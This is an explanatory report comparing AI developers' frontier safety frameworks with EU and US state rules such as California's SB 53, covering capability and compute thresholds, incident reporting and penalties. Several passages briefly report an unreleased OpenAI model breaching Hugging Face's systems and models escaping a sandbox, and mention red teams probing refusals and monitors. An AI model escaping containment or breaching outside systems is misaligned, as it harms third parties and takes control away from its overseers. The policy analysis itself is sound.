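# How company AI policies and government regulation shape each other

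## What company AI policies and government rules are, and what it means for them to converge

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. Such a model might one day help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into computer networks on a large scale, or act outside its developer's control. Since 2023 the companies have written their own policies for handling these dangers. Legislators in the European Union and several American states later wrote rules for the same models, and those rules require documents much like the ones the companies already had.

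The company document is usually called a frontier safety framework. In it, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these frameworks define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards. Most also explain how the company will protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it), when it would halt a release, and how it will revise the framework.

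### One rule, from test to decision

A framework centres on a conditional rule. In the general form given by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. The essay uses weapons advice as an example, and OpenAI has a rule of this kind. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes the safeguards the company expects to need and how it will confirm that they are sufficient. In the wording that METR reproduces, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

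Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has crossed that line, which would involve giving determined amateurs some money, basic equipment and the model, asking them to make and release a weapon, and comparing them with a group that had no model. Evaluators use substitutes. In the expensive ones, volunteers do laboratory work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. In the cheaper ones, which were the most common when the Carnegie Endowment essay appeared, the model answers questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be much use to a weapon-maker, but a good score doesn't show that a model would be. A bad score is informative only if the testers tried hard to get a good one, because better prompting, further training or extra tools can bring out abilities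 that a plain test misses.

If the model does well on the tests, the company can run harder ones or act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Some frameworks build in a margin by requiring safeguards when a model comes near the threshold. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds software that watches for them. It also tightens security around the weights, since anyone who steals them can remove the refusals. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then tries to get past the refusals and the monitoring software. If it succeeds, the company should hold the model back until it has fixed the fault. OpenAI's framework blocks the release of a model at the "High" level without adequate safeguards. At the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

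In practice, companies have tended to act when they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, without waiting for confirmation that it had. Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattack for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Earlier OpenAI models had rated High at most, according to *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026), and the company responded with more testing of its safeguards and tighter internal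 handling of Astra.

Within two weeks OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The if-then rule does not deserve all the credit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stronger safeguards: the Astra results and a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

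### From company policy to courtroom

Throughout, the company set the threshold, interpreted the results and judged its own safeguards. Other instruments involve judges outside the company, and these instruments can be ranked by how much outside force backs them.

A company's own policy has the least outside force. The company writes it, checks it and can rewrite it, and a breach damages the company's reputation at most, unless a law attaches a penalty. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. A policy with little outside force can still be strict. OpenAI (2026) says its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements in places.

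A public pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a promise that a company makes openly, usually to a government. Anyone can compare the promise with the outcome, but nobody can impose a penalty for breaking it. Examples include the commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Tam's *United States* groups with the federal government's voluntary, industry-led measures.

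A code of practice depends on a statute for its force. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which experts prepared with industry participation, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Lawyers call this arrangement co-regulation. A developer can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, as METR explains in a comparison of the frontier AI laws. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks compliance. A developer that breaches its duties risks a fine under Article 101 of the Act of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

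Legislators write the duties in a statute and public authorities enforce them, but the statute need not specify the safeguards. Under California's SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time the developer violates it. This arrangement is known as enforced self-regulation. Illinois will add a yearly outside audit starting in 2028.

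Liability in court comes last on the scale and in time, because it begins with an injury. Nobody inspects the developer beforehand. The injured person sues, and a judge or jury decides whether the developer took reasonable care, a standard that judges have built up case by case and that legislators can change. A developer that loses pays damages, which grow with the harm. A court deciding what reasonable care required may look at what other developers commonly do and at what the defendant promised in its own policy, so a company's policy can gain legal weight without a vote by any legislature.

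### Compute thresholds

Legislators also need to specify which developers a rule covers, preferably before anyone has tested a model. Most frontier AI laws do this by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, ten times the EU's, and METR notes that most of the duties in those states' laws apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

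A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

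Such a figure is useful because the developer can calculate it in advance, whereas a capability threshold requires all the testing described above. But it measures what went into a model and is only a rough indicator of what the model can do. It is also becoming less reliable because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The European AI Office can partly correct for this by exempting a model above the threshold or including one below it.

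### Three kinds of convergence

People who say that company policies and public rules are converging may mean any of three things. Convergence of instruments means that companies and governments use the same kind of tool, such as a written framework with capability thresholds. Convergence of scope means that they address the same risks in the same models. Convergence of practice means that developers actually run the tests and apply the safeguards that both the policies and the rules call for.

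Safety frameworks can cover different risks. The EU Code and California's SB 53 both call for one, but only the Code lists harmful manipulation of people, while SB 53 names AI systems that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own. Company frameworks differ more widely. The risks listed by Cohere, a Canadian developer, include malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, whereas most of its peers start with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

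China shows the reverse, with similar concerns but different instruments. A national standards committee there, TC260, has published guidance that lists weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control as risks, which also appear in Western company frameworks. The binding Chinese rules rely mainly on registration and security assessments before release, and Zhang and colleagues judge that these rules aim mainly at harmful content and ordinary security. Their paper recommends that China require threshold-based frameworks, which suggests that it does not yet do so.

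Practice can differ from both. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a framework, but Zhang and colleagues count eight that have not published one. Conversely, the Chinese developer DeepSeek is not among the twelve companies that METR lists as having published frameworks, but it has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber ability, though it disclosed no results. Practice is also the hardest of the three to observe. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because no standardised external audit existed. Most claims of convergence therefore rest on comparing documents, which can establish only the first two kinds.

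### Why the two sides come to look alike

Company policies and government rules can be similar for quite different reasons, one of which is that one side copied the other. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies also copy from laws. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices line up with the California law and the EU Code. Sometimes a company framework had itself borrowed from government, as when Anthropic loosely modelled the safety levels in its first framework on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories.

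Companies and governments can also respond similarly to the same event without copying each other. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use in state bodies, and an industry alliance issued guidance on monitoring the software and shutting it down. Both were reacting to the same product and warnings, but the alliance has state backing, so its response may not have been fully independent of the government's.

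A legislator's text may also resemble a company's because the same few specialists advised both sides. Anthropic developed the first framework with METR, which published a general proposal in the same month. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment essay, had helped develop the idea in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it. He then recommended company adoption as a way to prototype regulation.

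Each explanation calls for different evidence. Copying should leave traces in wording and sequence, and an odd phrase or arbitrary number that appears in two texts is stronger evidence than a shared general idea. The RAISE Act, signed three months after SB 53, has nearly identical text, which is hard to explain without copying between legislatures. If an event caused the convergence, both sides should change soon afterwards on the matter that went wrong, and neither should have had the provision before. If shared advisers caused it, their names should appear in author lists, employment records and consultation papers. Their idea should also appear in their own writing before it appears in either text, and it should be weaker in places where they did not help with the drafting.

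The order of events gives only a partial answer on this test. Company frameworks came first, in 2023, and the EU Code and SB 53 followed in 2025, so the companies cannot have taken the original idea from those two texts. But METR was involved from the start, so the dates are equally consistent with shared advisers and with copying. Drafting records would be better evidence. More than one account can also be true. For example, an accident might prompt a legislature to act, and it might then base its law on a company policy that outside experts helped write.

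### Milestones, September 2023 to December 2026

The later entries below are largely about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In November 2026, one of its two sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Democrats will hold both chambers of the Congress that inherits the question, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that the states may still move faster. This was still the situation in early December, when Keith (2026) reported on the dispute in *Panelists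 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The August entry on OpenAI comes from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, takes effect | Anthropic |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks; four more join later | METR |
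| July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears | Zhang and colleagues |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, in force from 1 January 2026 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 11 December 2025 | A US executive order sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's revised policy drops its commitment to pause development if safeguards are inadequate | Zhang and colleagues |
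| 23 July 2026 | Two members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
| 2 August 2026 | The European AI Office gains power to enforce the AI Act's duties on frontier models | METR |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces that it is rewriting its Preparedness Framework | Axios |
| 2 December 2026 | The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states continue to legislate | Keith |

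## How closely company policies and public rules now match

In 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, compared nine texts on frontier AI in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The paper sets out each text's main duties, who owes them, and which models and harms they cover. Six of the texts are US state bills: California's SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630. The other three are the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

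The nine texts largely agree on how to govern a model. All of them call for developers to write a safety framework, assess a model's risks, reduce those risks and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary. All but Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures such as protecting the weights, and all but the Seoul commitments and the RAISE Act protect employees who report dangers. The texts agree less about involving outsiders. Illinois requires an outside audit, whereas California only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

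The texts differ in who they cover, how large a model must be to fall under them, which dangers count, and how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic. SB 1047 would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as developers, while SB 53 binds only developers. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

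The nine texts are not independent, since state legislators borrowed from one another, and not all of them are law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were still pending when CSIS wrote. A bigger weakness is that only one text comes from a single company, Anthropic, and it is not a policy the company follows. CSIS chose it because Anthropic wrote it to inform the debate over these bills. The study can therefore show that the laws resemble one company's recommendations, but not whether they resemble the policies companies have adopted.

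### What company frameworks have in common

In August 2024, METR had only three company AI safety frameworks to compare, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025 it had twelve. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that more than half of the frameworks known at the time were announced in 2025.

METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements. The table below shows how many include each one, alongside the closest duty that SB 53 places on large developers. The duties come from the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

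| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 | Nearest duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a released model | 12 | Describe how safeguards follow from risk assessments |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 | Describe internal governance and the use of third parties |
| Process for updating the framework | 12 | Review the framework at least once a year |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights |
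| Capability thresholds | 9 | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Describe how risk assessments enter the decision to release; no duty to halt |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Report results at release; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | None |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 | None |

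California has a matching duty for every element found in eleven or twelve companies' policies. But SB 53 does not require developers to state conditions under which they would halt development, as eight companies had done. (Anthropic was one of the eight and has since dropped its commitment.) SB 53 also does not specify how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities. The EU Code is closer to the stricter company frameworks on this point. Under the Code, developers should give evaluators enough computing power and staff and, where security allows, a version of the model with few safeguards. It recommends at least twenty business days of access before release.

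The twelve frameworks also differ more than the totals suggest. Cohere's includes four of the nine elements, while six companies' frameworks include all nine: the original three plus Meta, Microsoft and G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi.

Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made the most direct comparison in 2025 by checking several company frameworks against the safety and security measures in the EU Code. They found a great deal of alignment, according to CSIS. This is better evidence than the nine-text study because it compares policies that companies have adopted with a public rule. It does little to explain the alignment, though, since several of the frameworks predate the Code.

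Company policies and public rules match less closely on which risks they cover. According to METR's list, eleven of the twelve company frameworks address biological or chemical weapons, and ten name cyber offence. Six cover AI that automates AI research, which could advance the technology faster than safeguards can keep up. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code lists automated AI research as a separate risk. The Code does list manipulation, which only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA cover, and SB 53 includes crimes that an AI commits on its own, such as murder or theft, which no company on METR's list names.

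### An earlier measure, from 2024

Before most of these texts existed, academic and industry researchers measured the overlap in risks in much finer detail. For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), they read eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine companies. They worked line by line, without language models, and recorded every risk named. They sorted these into a four-level tree, grouping 314 specific risks into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four.

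Together, the company policies mentioned more risks than the government rules did. The EU's AI Act and data protection law mentioned 23 of the 45 risk categories, but the AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven. President Biden's executive order on AI, however, warned of harm to workers' rights and job quality, a risk that no company policy mentioned.

China came closest to a full match. Its interim rules for generative AI covered 20 categories. DeepSeek and Baidu, the two companies in the study that served mainland China, each included more than 90 per cent of these in their policies. The gaps were in unsafe autonomous operation and advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine. In their disclaimers, the companies told users to bear the risks of using the service.

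These figures are now out of date, and they cover only acceptable-use policies, in which a company tells its customers what they may not do with a model. The researchers chose these policies because they were easiest to compare with legal prohibitions, and deliberately left out frontier safety frameworks. A 90 per cent match in that study is therefore no evidence about tests for weapons advice. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark for testing the models themselves, soon reused the taxonomy.

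The study's warning about method, that agreement shrinks as the categories get finer, has held up better than its numbers. Every company policy prohibited harassment, for instance, but the taxonomy divides harassment into eleven forms, and no company named more than six.

### Scope, thresholds and deadlines

The same warning applies to the frontier laws, whose categories look similar in summary. The next table is based on METR's comparison of the laws, which METR updated in July 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

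| Regime | Compute and revenue thresholds | Risks covered | Deadlines for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | CBRN weapons; autonomous cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; loss of control | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
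| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, applicable since August 2025 | Above 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions in both directions; no revenue threshold | CBRN weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

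CSIS gives 15 days for Illinois, but METR cites the section of the act that sets 72 hours.

Every row includes cyberattacks, but the definitions differ. California's SB 53 counts an attack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Company frameworks focus mostly on models that help a malicious person carry out an attack. If a criminal gang used a model as an assistant and approved each step, the attack would meet the usual company definition but not SB 53's.

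California and the EU also set different thresholds for harm. California law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The EU's list of serious incidents includes the death of one person, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to the environment.

Deadlines are hard to compare on their own because the laws require reports of different events. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer has five days to report it under the EU Code, which counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Under California's SB 53, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The state's 15-day deadline, which looks like the slowest of the American ones, may therefore not apply to this theft.

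### How 10^26 spread

The American texts match most exactly on a training threshold of 10^26 operations, which did not come from any company framework. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 attached safety duties, including red-teaming, to models trained with at least that many operations. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. By then, state legislators had taken up the threshold.

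California's SB 1047 set two thresholds, 10^26 operations of training computation and a training cost of at least $100 million, and an early version of New York's RAISE Act used both. SB 53 kept the computation threshold but replaced the cost threshold with $500 million in developer revenue. The final RAISE Act, the Massachusetts bill and Illinois's SB 315 all adopted SB 53's two thresholds. Both numbers are arbitrary, so their recurrence suggests copying, in this case by one government from another. CSIS suggests that SB 53 locked other states into the same design once it had passed in a form that drew less opposition.

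The executive order also influenced Europe. According to CSIS, EU negotiators used the American threshold as a benchmark for their own frontier model rules, which they were working on at about the same time. They set the threshold for the heaviest duties ten times lower. A further threshold, 10^23, triggers basic duties on technical documentation and copyright.

The European threshold covers roughly six times as many models as the American one, based on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into AI models. In May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The American count is probably too low, since it rests on outside estimates. Epoch listed no Google or Anthropic model above 10^26, although METR names both companies among the developers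 that the state laws govern.

Michigan's bill sets its thresholds in money rather than computing power. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computation if its developer had also built more than $100 million worth of models in the previous twelve months. CSIS reads this as an attempt to include cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek's R1, which a high compute threshold would miss.

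Legislators can revise any of these numbers. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

### Two invented developers

Two hypothetical cases show how the thresholds work together. In the first, a firm with $2 billion in annual revenue trains its largest model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in the EU and all three American states.

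In the EU, the model is at five times the threshold. Unless the AI Office exempts it, the firm must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, as well as meet the basic documentation and copyright duties. If the firm has signed the Code, it also sends the AI Office a safety framework and, before the model goes on the market, a report on it. The firm normally brings in outside evaluators too, but need not if the model is similarly safe to an existing one or if the firm cannot find suitable experts.

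The firm has no duties under the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its model has had half the computation needed for those laws to apply, so the firm's revenue doesn't matter. But SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards the total. If the firm gave the model more than another 5 × 10^25 FLOP of such training, it would become a large frontier developer in California and would have to meet the full set of duties.

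A firm with $300 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have the same duties in the EU as the richer firm, because the EU rules have no revenue threshold. In California it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish a transparency report, which a committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes as high-level. According to the text in AGORA, the report includes the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, the firm's website, and a way to contact the firm.

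This smaller firm must also report critical safety incidents within the usual deadlines, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments at release, or send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. New York and Illinois will apply the same two thresholds from January 2027, and the yearly audit in Illinois will cover only large developers. However, California adds affiliates' revenue to the firm's own, so a subsidiary of a big technology group would count as large.

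The second model therefore has six times the computation of the first, yet no American law requires a framework for it. A company's own policy could be stricter in both cases, because nine of the twelve frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do. A firm with such a policy might have to restrict either model even where state law did not require it to.

### Similar headings, uneven content

These comparisons all record whether a text contains a given duty or commitment, but not how much it binds anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how binding the commitments are in the same twelve companies' frameworks. The study, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted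 groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework could score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, with "we may consider" earning less than "we will".

SaferAI's scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. METR's count for the same companies is much higher. METR looked for nine elements in each of twelve frameworks and found 89 of a possible 108, or 82 per cent. Microsoft has all nine elements but scores 18 per cent with SaferAI. A section on thresholds or oversight evidently gets full credit in METR's count but little from SaferAI.

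Companies scored lowest in the areas that would let an outsider predict what they will do. No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Plans for a model that escapes its developer's control mostly described future research. On governance, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

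Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against a standard they call aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. A fairer standard is what they call the peer ceiling, the score a framework would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. That score is 54 per cent, three times the median, so a large part of the shortfall cannot be put down to the field being young. The ceiling is highest for governance, at 75 per cent against a median of 20, and lowest for risk analysis, at 39 per cent, where even the best company documents offer little to copy.

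Rankings between companies are less reliable. SaferAI gives Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, because it also counts evidence from outside the frameworks. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers graded the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its February 2026 revision. They also graded only what companies had written, so scores depend on how detailed a document is, regardless of how careful the company is in practice.

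The zeros are harder to dismiss, since seeing that a commitment is missing takes less judgement than grading one that exists. California's law does little to fill such gaps. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but set no particular standards for what they disclose. A framework with vague thresholds could meet that requirement. The EU Code has stricter requirements, including measurable risk tiers and an explanation of how the developer decides that a risk is acceptable. All twelve company frameworks were weak on explaining how they make that decision.

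## Laws that make a company's own safety policy binding

California can penalise a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety framework, whether the framework is vague or precise. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite on how governments can police business, calls this approach enforced self-regulation. In their model, each company writes rules to suit its own operations, and a public agency either approves them, which makes them legally binding, or sends them back as too lax. The company's compliance staff check that everyone follows the rules and tell the agency if managers overrule them.

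More commonly, legislators specify the safeguard in the law. They could, for example, require every AI developer to keep model weights on encrypted machines that no employee can open alone. Inspectors can easily check compliance with such a rule, and it is the same for every developer. But it may suit one company's systems and not another's, and attackers may find a way around it long before the legislature changes it. Under SB 53, a developer instead describes how it protects its unreleased weights, and then must do what it described.

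In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examine when each of three ways to regulate firms makes sense. A government can prescribe what firms do, set a result they must achieve, such as a limit on emissions, or require them to study their own risks and plan for them. They call the third approach management-based regulation, and argue that it suits industries where firms differ a good deal and the government cannot easily measure results. Food safety is one of their examples. A processor works out where contamination could enter its production line, sets limits at those points and keeps records for inspectors. This approach uses the processor's knowledge of the line, which is much greater than the inspector's.

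Frontier AI meets both conditions, because developers build and run their models differently and nobody can directly measure how much danger a model adds. Coglianese and Lazer also saw that planning rules work better when a firm's interests are close to the public's. A food company loses customers if it poisons them, but an AI developer that skips a test may release its model sooner, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. When interests diverge this way, a government needs to either set detailed requirements for the plan or check it closely, and SB 53 does little of either. No California agency approves a framework before it takes effect, though Ayres and Braithwaite relied on such approval to keep company rules strict enough.

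### How SB 53 works

METR notes that the law applies to a developer as soon as it has begun training a model above the compute threshold, so duties can start before the model is finished. Whether a developer counts as large depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must write a framework, implement it, and display it prominently on its website, according to the official digest that CalMatters reproduces.

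The statute lists ten topics for the framework. Six were already common in company policies, including capability thresholds and the use of outside assessors. The developer must also explain how it draws on national and international standards, how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it widely in-house, and how it would identify and respond to a critical safety incident. The tenth topic is the risk from models the developer uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

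An undemanding answer may be enough. A developer could probably satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses any.

A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a short reason, according to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation. Nobody outside the company has to agree to the change, so a developer can withdraw an inconvenient promise as long as it does so before breaking it. The 30 days also make breaches harder to spot, because for up to a month the published version may not be the one the company is following.

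When a large developer publishes a transparency report on a new or substantially updated model, it must also list any steps besides risk assessments that it took to follow its framework. Outsiders can then compare the tests the company promised with the tests it reports. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, which limits this comparison.

Other reports go only to the state. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes anonymised totals. Before passing SB 53, legislators removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries sent to the office confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox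 and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the July 2026 Hugging Face breach.

A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited statement or breaking its own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A developer is not liable for a misleading statement if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so good faith does not excuse a developer that failed to follow its framework.

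SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that never publishes its required transparency report violates the law but faces no fine under it.

The Attorney General has to learn of a breach before bringing a case, and SB 53 sets up no regular inspections. Employees are the most likely source of that information. The law protects any California-based employee who reports a suspected violation to the authorities, and gives further protection to employees who assess or manage risk. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions before the bill passed.

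### The size of the penalty

The table compares the $1 million maximum fine with the revenue of three invented companies, the smallest of which is at the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The last column gives the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act.

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | €15 million |
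| $2 billion | 0.05% | 4.4 hours | $60 million |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | 26 minutes | $600 million |

The American maximum fine is fixed, while the European one rises with a company's turnover. If finishing a promised test delayed a model's release by a week, and the largest of these companies lost 1 per cent of that week's revenue as a result, the loss (about $3.8 million) would be nearly four times the maximum American fine for one violation. Even the $10 million ceiling in an earlier version of the bill would have been only 0.05 per cent of the company's annual revenue.

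The total could be larger, because the maximum applies to each violation and nobody yet knows how a court would count them. A developer that skipped the same promised test on five models might have committed one violation or five. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) puts the possible total in the millions of dollars, depending on how serious the breach is and how long it lasts. A fine of that size probably deters a large company less than the publicity and other lawsuits that could follow an official finding that it broke its own policy.

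### What New York and Illinois change

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since followed it closely. New York's RAISE Act requires a more detailed framework than SB 53, and developers will send their incident reports to the state's Department of Financial Services. When New York's governor signed the act, her office announced a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

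Illinois's SB 315 comes closer to requiring a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which it must renew every year. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Operating without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which the largest developers could easily pay.

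Illinois's amended whistleblower law also gives employees more freedom to speak, because it does not limit whom they may tell about a violation. METR suggests that it may therefore protect an employee who goes to the press. The state's yearly outside audit will check whether a developer followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe.

### Why a company might promise less

Ayres and Braithwaite foresaw that companies allowed to write their own rules might write them so as to make evasion easier. Applied to SB 53, the argument runs as follows:

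1. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its framework only if it can show that the developer's conduct departed from the text.
2. A precise promise is easier to break than a loose one, and a breach is easier to prove.
3. The developer chooses the wording, and no agency can reject it as too vague.
4. Customers, employees and other regulators do not make the developer pay much for loose wording.
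5. The developer therefore gains by making its promises looser or fewer.

Precise commitments expose a company to more legal risk, as Anthropic's missed evaluation deadline in 2024 illustrates. If SB 53 had been in force and the deadline had been part of Anthropic's legal framework, the state would have had a simple case, but it would have had almost no case if Anthropic had only promised to evaluate models "regularly".

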